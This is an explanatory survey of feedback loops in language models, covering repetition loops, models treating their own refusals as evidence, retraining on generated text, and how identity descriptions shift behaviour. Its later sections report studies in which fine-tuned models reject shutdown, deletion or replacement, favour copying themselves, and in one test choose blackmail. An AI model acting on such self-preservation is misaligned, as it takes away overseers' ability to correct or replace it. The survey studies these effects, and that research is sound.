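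The formula implies that the blends will separate when L is above 2 and b is small, so the informative result is the size of L. Raising the temperature of the feedback to τ divides L by τ. When Backour varied τ, blends starting at 75/25 and 25/75 separated at low temperatures and merged at high ones, with the change near an effective L of 2. But this test applied the recursion to the measured couplings without running the models again, so it provides little evidence about how the models would behave at other temperatures.

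Those runs also left out the distortion the network adds when processing a blend. Backour measured this distortion separately by comparing the share of a word put into the blend with the share recoverable from the network's final layer. A score of 1 means exact preservation, and 0 means the network acts as if only the larger component were present. The controls had the same architecture but random weights.

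| Model | Trained | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Larger models preserved blends less well, and training accounted for much of the loss. One likely reason is that ordinary training uses only whole tokens, so it never rewards keeping the proportions of a blend. The controls can't test this because they don't separate the effects of different aspects of training. In a three-word version, Backour asked for the colour of a blend of one half "blood" and one quarter each of "grass" and "sky". The first component's colour received 99.5% of the probability, averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question.

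The set-up omits several things that matter for other feedback loops. The theorems cover only positive L. L could not be negative in the measured runs, because each version continued with its most probable token. If each input instead favoured the other's continuation strongly enough, with L below −2, the blend would swing from one side to the other at every step. Backour also did not test whether losing the proportions makes a model worse at any task. The blends were artificial mixtures of two or three chosen words, whereas the soft inputs in Soft Thinking come from the model's own predictions.

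The collapse would be difficult to correct. A fixed adjustment to the weights can't work in general, because L and b depend on the context. For a blend of K tokens, Backour proves that an exact correction can need at least K − 1 separate pieces of information about the context. That result depends on a condition the study did not check in real models.

### Text that repeats itself

Ordinary generation can also reinforce itself, without a forecast. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, the model often got stuck repeating one sentence, although consecutive repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of the human text. To find out why, the researchers repeated a sentence in the context up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each of its tokens.

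A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding writes probable sentences, so this helps explain why it is so prone to loops. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of copying what came next in an earlier passage when the last few words match it.

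To control the gain directly, they fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, training it to give each copy a set fraction of the previous copy's probability. The model then repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

Repetition became less severe as models and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to nine open reasoning models. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, although QwQ-32B, whose output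 it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Looping became rarer at higher temperatures.

A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. They illustrate this with a small network trained to navigate a maze of five branches. At each step, the example walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch is hard to learn, but returning to the start is easy. A network that can't distinguish the branches gives each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, so greedy decoding always picks the return, which has probability 0.3. The trained network reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with 20% for a random choice of branch.

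This kind of loop can occur without feedback, because the probability of returning can stay at 0.3 throughout. Feedback makes the loop harder to leave. When the researchers made just one in every thousand training examples an endless loop, the trained network's probability of returning rose towards 1 as it looped. Real reasoning models show a similar rise. Their probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, and then the next repetition becomes increasingly likely.

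Temperature helped the network escape but did not correct what the network had learned. In a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes took wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 reached the goal about 72% of the time, and its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with the 24.6 a perfect learner would have needed.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got stuck on 62% of them. Commercial models from 2025 did better. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. The comparison is loose because the commercial models ran with their default sampling settings. Repeated digits occurred in every kind of model, but repeated statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Some digit loops persisted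 even at temperature 1.

In the model examined most closely, the text began to loop before it repeated word for word. While the sentences still differed, the network's internal states were already returning to the same few clusters. Once exact repetition started, uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, although the two papers' figures partly agree. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, looping fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3 models, it stayed between 27% and 31% at all three sizes tested. Larger models may therefore loop less within some families, while differences in training may matter more between families.

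### Counting one's own output as evidence

A model can also go wrong by drawing conclusions from its own words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there.

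Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and happens to pick box 1. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it raises the probability that the prize is in box 1 from 1/2 to 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. The true probability is still 1/2, because the model picked at random.

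The error disappears if the model treats its choice as an intervention, written do(a), instead of an observation, a. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible state θ by the probability that this state would have led to the observed choice:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

For the expert, P(a | θ) is 1 if the box is the right one and 0 otherwise. When the model chooses the box itself, θ doesn't influence the choice, so this factor drops out and P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

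Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own pick as the expert's, the pick also multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall. If all five machines were equally likely to be best at the start, the model's confidence in machine 3 rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

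In one simulated run, a model that made this mistake picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. The model got stuck on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with this mistake. In the three runs where the model treated its picks as interventions, it tried more machines and mostly ended on the best one. Three runs of each kind would be weak evidence alone, but the calculation shows why the difference arises.

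The same thing could happen in a conversation. People who refuse a request often have reasons that the text doesn't include, so a model that has refused a borderline request by chance might treat its refusal as evidence that the request was dangerous, and refuse the next one too. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the text settles the question, and large when the text is ambiguous. They ran no experiment on a language model.

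Feeding back a self-forecast can lead to a similar mistake. A forecast read from a model's activations usually contains no information that the model lacks, so treating it as independent evidence makes the model more confident without justification. Multiplying p by an identical forecast has this effect, because it only lowers the temperature.

The correct inference depends on what caused what, so telling the model which words are its own isn't enough. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model makes its own choices while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. The training penalizes the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, whatever the model chose. This requires an expert throughout, because if the model's choice differs from the one in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

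### Retraining on generated text

Ortega and colleagues warn of a slower loop as well. If a model's text ends up on the web and developers train the next model on it, that model will learn the first one's mistakes as facts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates when these mistakes fade. Let P* be the distribution of real text and P_t that of generation t. If a share λ_t of the next training set comes from the latest model, then a model that fits this set exactly has the distribution

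P_{t+1} = (1 − λ_t)P* + λ_t P_t

This has the same form as arithmetic mixing, with the real text as the baseline. Subtracting P* from both sides shows that each generation multiplies the error by the synthetic share λ_t, so the remaining error is the initial error times the product of all the synthetic shares.

Suppose a model trained only on real text would refuse 30% of the time, but the first model refuses 50% of the time. If 90% of every later training set is synthetic, the 20-point error falls to 18 points, then about 16, and is still 7 points after ten generations. If only 50% is synthetic, the error falls to just over 1 point after four generations. The error stays at 20 points if the later training sets contain no real text, and it disappears after one generation trained only on real text.

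The error can still vanish if the share of real text declines towards zero, as long as it declines slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on multiply the error by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the error tends to zero. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fall too fast, so half of the initial error remains. The error vanishes only if the shares of real text add up to infinity or some generation uses real text alone.

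Developers often keep old data, which slows the recovery because the first model's errors stay in the pool. Suppose each round adds equal amounts of real and generated text, and the initial pool is the size of one round's additions. Reducing the error to a tenth of its initial value then takes about 126 rounds, compared with four if the developer discards the old data each round.

Hardt's result assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so new generations of the model introduce no new errors. Real training sets are finite, and a model trained on samples can miss rare kinds of text, which then become rarer. If the text from every generation overstated the refusal rate by ε, the error would settle at λε/(1 − λ) rather than vanish, as in the faster loop.

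Hardt also considers predictions that strongly influence their own outcomes, such as when a site uses estimates of how long people will watch a video to decide how prominently to display it. Suppose the outcome equals a stable part plus β times the prediction. Retraining on the outcomes converges only if β lies between −1 and 1, which is the slope test again. A penalty δ on large predictions changes the slope from β to β/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty makes any such loop converge. The penalty also shrinks the predictions, which is acceptable for ranking videos because only the order matters, but not for a refusal display, which must show the correct number.

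When the response is linear, a developer can calculate the fixed point without waiting for the loop to converge. In the refusal example, the first three figures were 30%, 45% and 52.5%. The changes are 15 and 7.5 points, so the gain is 7.5/15 = 0.5. The stable part is 45% − 0.5 × 30% = 30%, so the fixed point is 30%/(1 − 0.5) = 60%. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining suffice for this calculation even when the loop would never converge on its own. With measured refusal rates, sampling noise would make the estimated gain less exact.

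### Comparing the remedies

Three of the remedies can be compared on the bias example, in which the model refuses 30% of the time without a forecast, the forecaster overshoots by 5 percentage points, and the mixing weight is 0.9. For fresh evidence, the table assumes that half of the replies the forecaster learns from come from conversations in which the model received no forecast.

| Remedy | Refusal rate after many rounds | Drawback |
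|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| Smaller weight (λ = 0.5) | 35% | The forecast has less influence |
| Fresh evidence (half the replies) | 38% | Some conversations must go without the forecast |
| A cut in the loop (unread forecasts only) | 34.5% | The forecast may not match behaviour after feedback |

The simplest remedy is a smaller weight, which also lowers the gain when the response is curved. But a smaller weight defeats the purpose if the developer wants the forecast to have a strong effect. The weight has to be small enough to bring the gain below 1. A limit on how far an input can move, like the one in Latent Refinement Decoding, does not ensure that.

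Fresh evidence corrects the forecaster without changing the weight. If a share φ of the forecaster's evidence comes from undisturbed replies, the gain falls from λ to λ(1 − φ), and the rate settles at b + λε/(1 − λ(1 − φ)). Real text has the same role in retraining. Fresh evidence and real text stop errors from accumulating, although they don't remove an error that the forecaster makes anew each time.

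If the loop is cut, no forecast depends on behaviour that earlier forecasts have changed, so the overshoot adds λε = 4.5 points once and does not compound. Treating outputs as interventions cuts less of the loop, because the model's words can still affect what happens next but no longer count as evidence about the world. With arithmetic mixing, an accurate forecast that the model does not read stays accurate after feedback. A forecast that the model reads in its prompt may become inaccurate, so a display that always shows 30% can be stable but wrong.

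Raising the temperature helps in loops where small preferences grow with each round, and temperature is often the easiest setting to change. With the S-shaped refusal response, dividing the log-odds by more than 2 makes the 50% fixed point attracting. Every starting forecast then leads to 50%, even if the model would otherwise have refused almost always or almost never. Sampling temperature is less precise because it acts on single tokens and may change the odds of a refusal by some other factor.

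A program could also intervene only when a loop seems to be starting. Duan and colleagues tracked a running total of shifts in a model's internal states, which tend to change as the model begins to second-guess itself repeatedly. They report that this total predicted loops of repeated statements early enough to act, but not loops of repeated digits. The program could then raise the temperature or return to an earlier point in the text, leaving the rest of the output unchanged.

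## How descriptions of itself change a model's behaviour

The sentence "You refuse this request 30% of the time" forecasts one kind of reply. A developer can also tell a model what kind of thing it is, for example a particular file of trained numbers or the whole series of models it belongs to. Such a description may change many replies, even though it mentions none in particular. The developer can supply it through fine-tuning, the text used in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), or a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

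### Five meanings of "I"

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. They wrote five definitions of "I", each of which also specifies when "I" ends.

| Version | "I" refers to | "I" ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of trained parameters | No copy of those parameters exists |
| Instance | One running process and its current context | That process ends |
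| Family | The whole series of related models | The series has no members left |
| Goal | The objective the model works towards | No system pursues that objective |
| Preference | The model's stable preferences | Nothing has those preferences |

Hao and Ho started with 100 questions about identity and had an AI model paraphrase each one 11 times, giving 1,200 questions including the originals. Another model answered them according to each definition. A check then removed any answer that stated or implied a preference, an intention, an action or a value judgement, so the training text contained no examples of a model defending itself. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on each definition separately, producing 25 models. "The weights version" below means the five models trained on the weights definition.

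### Which changes the models reject

In the main test, the system prompt described the model as running in a production service. The operator then proposed a change that would end one of the five things in the table, such as replacing the model's parameters and deleting every old copy. The operator said the service would work equally well either way and left the decision to the model. Hao and Ho sampled 64 replies per scenario from each model.

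They report that each version became more likely to reject the end of whatever it identified with. The increases were 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference. They describe these as changes from the untrained models, but their per-model results don't fit that description. The untrained models already rejected having their preferences replaced in 97% of decisions, so that rate could not have risen by 24 points. The reported figures match, to within about three points, the difference between each version and the average of the other four.

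The table shows rejection rates (%), calculated here as averages of the per-model results.

| Version | Parameters replaced | Process ended | Rest of model series deleted | Objective replaced | Preferences replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53 | 29 | 39 | 69 | 97 |
| Weights | 71 | 11 | 52 | 52 | 74 |
| Instance | 59 | 62 | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| Family | 5 | 3 | 82 | 33 | 41 |
| Goal | 11 | 4 | 38 | 69 | 64 |
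| Preference | 23 | 9 | 71 | 76 | 91 |

Rejection of the relevant change was higher than in the untrained models by 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family. It was unchanged for goal and 6 points lower for preference.

A general rise in self-protection can't explain the results for four of the versions, whose average rejection rate over the five changes fell from 57% to between 33% and 54% after training. This is clearest in the family version, which nearly always defended its series but almost never its own parameters. The instance version, however, may have become more protective in general, since it rejected four of the five changes more often than the untrained models did, and its average rose to 73%.

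The five versions can still be compared with each other, because all had the same amount and form of training. The weights version was the most likely to defend the parameters, the instance version the process, and the family version the series. But the goal version defended the objective less often than the instance and preference versions did.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Untrained Gemma-4-31B rejected the end of its process every time, and training it to identify with that process lowered the rate to 22%. Untrained gpt-oss-120b reached a decision about its parameters in only 9 of 64 replies, so its baseline is very rough. Hao and Ho trained each version with a single random seed, and every test was a hypothetical choice between fixed options.

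Telling a model when it ends is not enough to make it resist that end. Hao and Ho trained a sixth version to identify with its weights together with the tools, access and memory it acts through. Like the weights version, it was defined as ending when its parameters no longer exist anywhere. But it rejected their deletion in only 45% of decisions, less often than the untrained models did.

### Replacements, copies and successors

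An identical copy can preserve a model's weights, goal or preferences, but not its running process. Hao and Ho used this difference to test whether the models were applying their definitions. They proposed shutting down the current system, deleting its parameters and giving its work to either an identical or an unrelated replacement. In separate questions, they asked whether to make a copy with no practical benefit, and how to train a more capable successor. The figures are percentages, averaged over the five models.

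| Version | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement | Approves a copy of itself | Approves a copy of an unrelated system | Trains successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47 | 58 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Weights | 74 | 18 | 53 | 29 | 11 |
| Instance | 11 | 5 | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Family | 74 | 28 | 42 | 19 | 48 |
| Goal | 95 | 52 | 43 | 16 | 44 |
| Preference | 84 | 13 | 45 | 25 | 43 |

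The replacement results are the best evidence that the models had learned more than a reaction to certain words. Both proposals delete the current system's parameters, but the weights version accepted deletion four times as often when the same parameters would still exist elsewhere. The instance version, whose process would end under either proposal, rejected both.

The models' approval of copies goes beyond the definitions, none of which says that more copies would be better. Hao and Ho conclude that a model can come to favour replicating itself without any goal that requires it. However, the trained models also became more willing to copy an unrelated system. The gap between the two approval rates was 15 points before training and 20 to 27 points afterwards for the four definitions that describe something a copy could preserve. Gemma instead became less willing to copy itself, approving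 in 69% of replies before training but in at most 12% after training on those four definitions.

The successor results also allow a milder reading. The scenario presented the decision as the model's and contained no instruction about which option to choose, although Hao and Ho write that models made the successor their continuation "against the operator's instruction". In a related test, trained versions of three models chose which features a successor should inherit, and their choices were much the same for an unrelated system's successor as for their own. Those choices look more like a general view of how to build successors than an attempt to survive.

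### An identity in the prompt

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can alter behaviour in ways unrelated to the description. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, avoids this by putting the description of the model's identity in the system prompt. As Hao and Ho summarize it, the paper argues that a model could identify with its instance, weights, persona or lineage, among other things, and that which one it identifies with can affect its behaviour as much as a change of goals.

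*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay from July 2026, includes an experiment in which an assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down, which would end its work on the goal. Changing the identity in the prompt affected the choice about as much as changing the goal did.

Changing an identity prompt is closer than fine-tuning to the earlier test of setting a forecast to a chosen value, because the weights stay fixed while the description changes. But an identity prompt can change more than the model's self-model. For example, a prompt that calls the model a lineage with a long history may also suggest that the scene comes from a story about machines that want to survive.

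The same paper found that models differ in which descriptions they say they prefer. GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or a tool, while Claude models preferred to be described as agents with coherent intentions. The essay suggests that OpenAI may have trained its models to play down their own agency. These stated preferences may show only how each company taught its models to talk about themselves.

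### Pretraining on text about AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems, much of it about AI that deceives people or refuses to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes models behave the same way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

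The models then answered 4,174 questions as "an AI assistant". Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them bad. In one question, the assistant was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows how often (%) each model chose the bad action before any training as a chatbot.

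| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect, limited to the questions they covered. Even the 51% is hard to interpret, because a model that chose at random would score 50%. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, although the filter changed other things too. It removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers repeated others to replace them.

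None of the four models was given documents about people making the same good choices, so it isn't clear whether the successful model learned how AI systems behave or just which of two actions sounds more responsible.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be chatbots in the same way. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples late in pretraining instead, the harm survived the chatbot training.

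### Acting to make a prediction true

One explanation of these results is that the model acts to make its picture of itself come true. This explanation draws on active inference, a neuroscientific theory of brains and behaviour. In this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep the prediction error, the mismatch between prediction and input, small. It can do this by changing the prediction, which is perception or learning, or by changing the input, which is action. For example, a person who expects to feel a cup in their hand, but doesn't, can change the expectation or pick up the cup.

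If every expectation could change, nobody would need to act. The theory therefore assumes that some expectations hardly change, and these work like desires. Someone who is cold, for example, keeps expecting a normal body temperature and puts on a coat to make that expectation true again.

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that such an agent chooses actions by assuming it has achieved its goals and inferring which actions it most probably took. Suppose a person is equally likely to put on a coat or wait, and that the coat makes them warm with probability 0.9 and waiting does so with probability 0.2. Given that they end up warm, the probability that they put on the coat is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, so the agent favours the coat.

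The agent also needs a self-model, because its own movements cause much of what it senses. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* (Venter, 2018) describes a view on which people model themselves as they model anyone else, as a set of hidden causes such as character traits and intentions. Venter objects that people also know themselves in a way they can't know others. Someone who feels their own hand grasp a cup can't be wrong about whose hand it is, as they could be if they only watched the hand in a mirror.

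Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models are an unusual kind of active inference agent. Training text serves as the model's sensory input, which it learns to predict. The model's outputs are its actions, because people publish them, follow their advice and feed them to other software, which changes the text that later models are trained on. When they wrote, this feedback loop was slow and mostly incomplete, because developers trained new models about once a year and those models learned little from earlier models' actions. They expected the feedback to become faster and more complete as developers trained models on earlier models' outputs, on conversations with users and eventually on live data.

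Kulveit's earlier post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, gives an example in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula, its users learn it, and some repeat it in papers and blogs. When the next model trains on that text, any part of its computation that produces the same explanation predicts the text well, so training strengthens it. This process moves the world towards the model's prediction, even though the model has no goal of doing so.

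*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* applies the idea to single decisions. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is probable but isn't a goal, because it does not depend on the predictor's actions. The essay notes that this definition of a goal leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. It suggests that such ambitions work like a strong bias towards one belief, which forces beliefs about diet and training to adapt.

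### Playing a character

A second explanation is that the model infers which character it is writing and writes what that character would do. Such accounts often call the network a simulator, because it can continue text by many different people and characters without being any of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. Pretraining teaches the network to write many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Evidence about the Assistant, including a plain statement about it, can then change how the network writes the character.

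On this view, the network learned from the training answers in Hao and Ho's study what sort of character the Assistant is. People, animals and fictional robots usually resist their own end, so a character that believes it is a file of parameters would object to someone deleting the file, even if the training text never mentioned objecting.

In one example from Marks and colleagues, the model's behaviour almost certainly came from fiction. They began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal comes from a well-known thought experiment about AI taking over the world, and they think the model is very unlikely to have learned it from being trained as a chatbot.

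Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and some of these models later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the prompts in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but writing it on request is not a sign of a malicious character. In another study, the internal feature that most strongly controlled this kind of change in GPT-4o was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

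The account's weakness is that it can fit almost any behaviour that a person or fictional machine might show. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro still sometimes takes the unethical option when it recognizes that a scenario is an artificial test. In one case its reasoning noted that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites this as evidence that the model predicts the most coherent continuation, including its own part in it, but the model could equally be writing the villain that the scene seems to call for. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

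### Learning statements like any other facts

The third explanation is that training on statements can teach a model a fact, which the model then uses wherever it applies. This explanation requires neither a self-prediction nor a character. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. In another study, a model read documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code only during evaluations. It then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

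Marks and colleagues take both results as support for the character account. But a model could behave this way by looking up what it has learned about a name, just as it would write about Paris after reading that Paris is in France. If so, Hao and Ho's weights version would have learned a rule that links certain parameters to the word "I", and applied it when a question mentioned those parameters.

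### What the experiments rule out

The replacement test rules out the simplest form of this third explanation, in which the models only learned to attach importance to words like "parameters". Another of Hao and Ho's results supports this, as the models seem to have applied the definitions quite literally. When asked which three parts of a system a second deployment should keep, the family version chose the archive of earlier models in only about 5% of replies. When Hao and Ho reworded that option to mean the model series itself, including planned successors, the family version chose it in 90%, compared with 20% for the untrained models.

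But a rule about what "I" refers to doesn't by itself imply that "I" should continue, so something else has to explain the step from "this would end me" to "I decline". The character account explains it by the behaviour of characters in other text. The self-prediction account could explain it by a fixed expectation of continuing to exist, but neither Hao and Ho nor Tice and colleagues measured such an expectation. Both accounts have trouble explaining the sixth version, which had the same definition of its end as the weights version but did not resist it more than an untrained model did.

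The pretraining results show that a description can change a model's behaviour without being about that model. The documents described AI systems in general, and they affected behaviour when the prompt identified the model as an AI system. This fits both the character account and ordinary learning. It also fits the self-prediction account if the model uses what it learned about AI to predict its own next action.

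None of these experiments tests the distinctive idea of active inference, that a system changes the world to reduce its prediction error. The models in Hao and Ho's tests gave single answers and never saw the consequences. For single answers, the self-prediction and character accounts may not differ, because the network's prediction of what its character will say is also its output.

Three further experiments could separate the explanations. The first would train a model on the same definitions, but make them about a differently named AI. If self-prediction drives the effect, the model's decisions about itself should hardly change. If the model is learning what AI characters are like, some of the effect should carry over to those decisions. If the effect is ordinary learning, the model should use the definitions when deciding about the other AI, and they should affect its decisions about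 itself only as far as the two cases seem alike.

Another experiment would present the definitions as lines the model has been asked to recite in a play. The model would learn the same sentences, but they would no longer be evidence about the Assistant. The character account predicts that most of the effect would disappear, as it did when prompts asked for insecure code. That result would be weaker evidence against ordinary learning, because a model can also learn to say something only on request.

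The most direct test of active inference would use a prediction that no character the model might play has any reason to care about. Suppose a model doing a long task predicts that its log will have 40 entries at the end, and researchers secretly delete some of them. A system that acts to make its predictions true should add entries until there are 40, whereas one playing a competent assistant should carry on with the task or report the missing entries. Researchers could also edit the model's internal forecast of its next answer without changing the features that represent its character, and then do the reverse, though it may be hard to change one without the other.

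### Choosing a description

A developer can use the effect without knowing which explanation is right. Tice and colleagues needed documents about well-behaved AI to make up only about 1% of the training text, and could add them late. Among the models they had also trained as chatbots, those trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, and those trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end did so 15.2% of the time. Adding the documents lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

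The evidence that a good description stabilizes good conduct is mixed. The improvement survived chatbot training and further training on harmless material. But Tice and colleagues found that it did not stop a model from becoming broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Their models were also far smaller than current chatbots, and they tested only which of two actions a model said it would pick.

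The evidence that describing AI as bad makes it behave badly is weaker than the idea's popularity might suggest. In the pretraining study, descriptions of malign AI made the finished chatbot more malign only when they came late in pretraining. When they were spread throughout pretraining, the chatbot behaved slightly better than one trained on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as showing that such descriptions lead to a more malign chatbot.

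Descriptions that seem neutral may need as much care. None of Hao and Ho's definitions was safe in every respect. A model given the instance definition rarely approved copies of itself but objected to most changes, including a restart. A model given the goal definition accepted nearly any replacement that kept its objective, but often trained its successor as a continuation of itself. A developer who wants a model to accept correction would have to decide which of these tendencies matters more, then measure them in the finished model.

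A model's false description of itself could do harm even if the model never behaves as described. Marks and colleagues predict that training a chatbot to keep its system prompt confidential by claiming ignorance of it would make the chatbot more willing to lie elsewhere, because only a dishonest character would make that claim. Training it to reply that it can't share the prompt would keep the prompt confidential without that side effect. They make a similar prediction about training a model to deny having emotions, since the network might learn to represent the Assistant as having emotions and hiding them.

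Asking a model is a poor way to check whether a description has changed its behaviour. Self-reports tend to be generic, and a model that has learned a description will probably repeat it either way. If the behaviour has several fixed points, a description might also determine which one the model settles into. To test this, researchers would have to push the model away from its described behaviour over a long conversation and see whether it returns.
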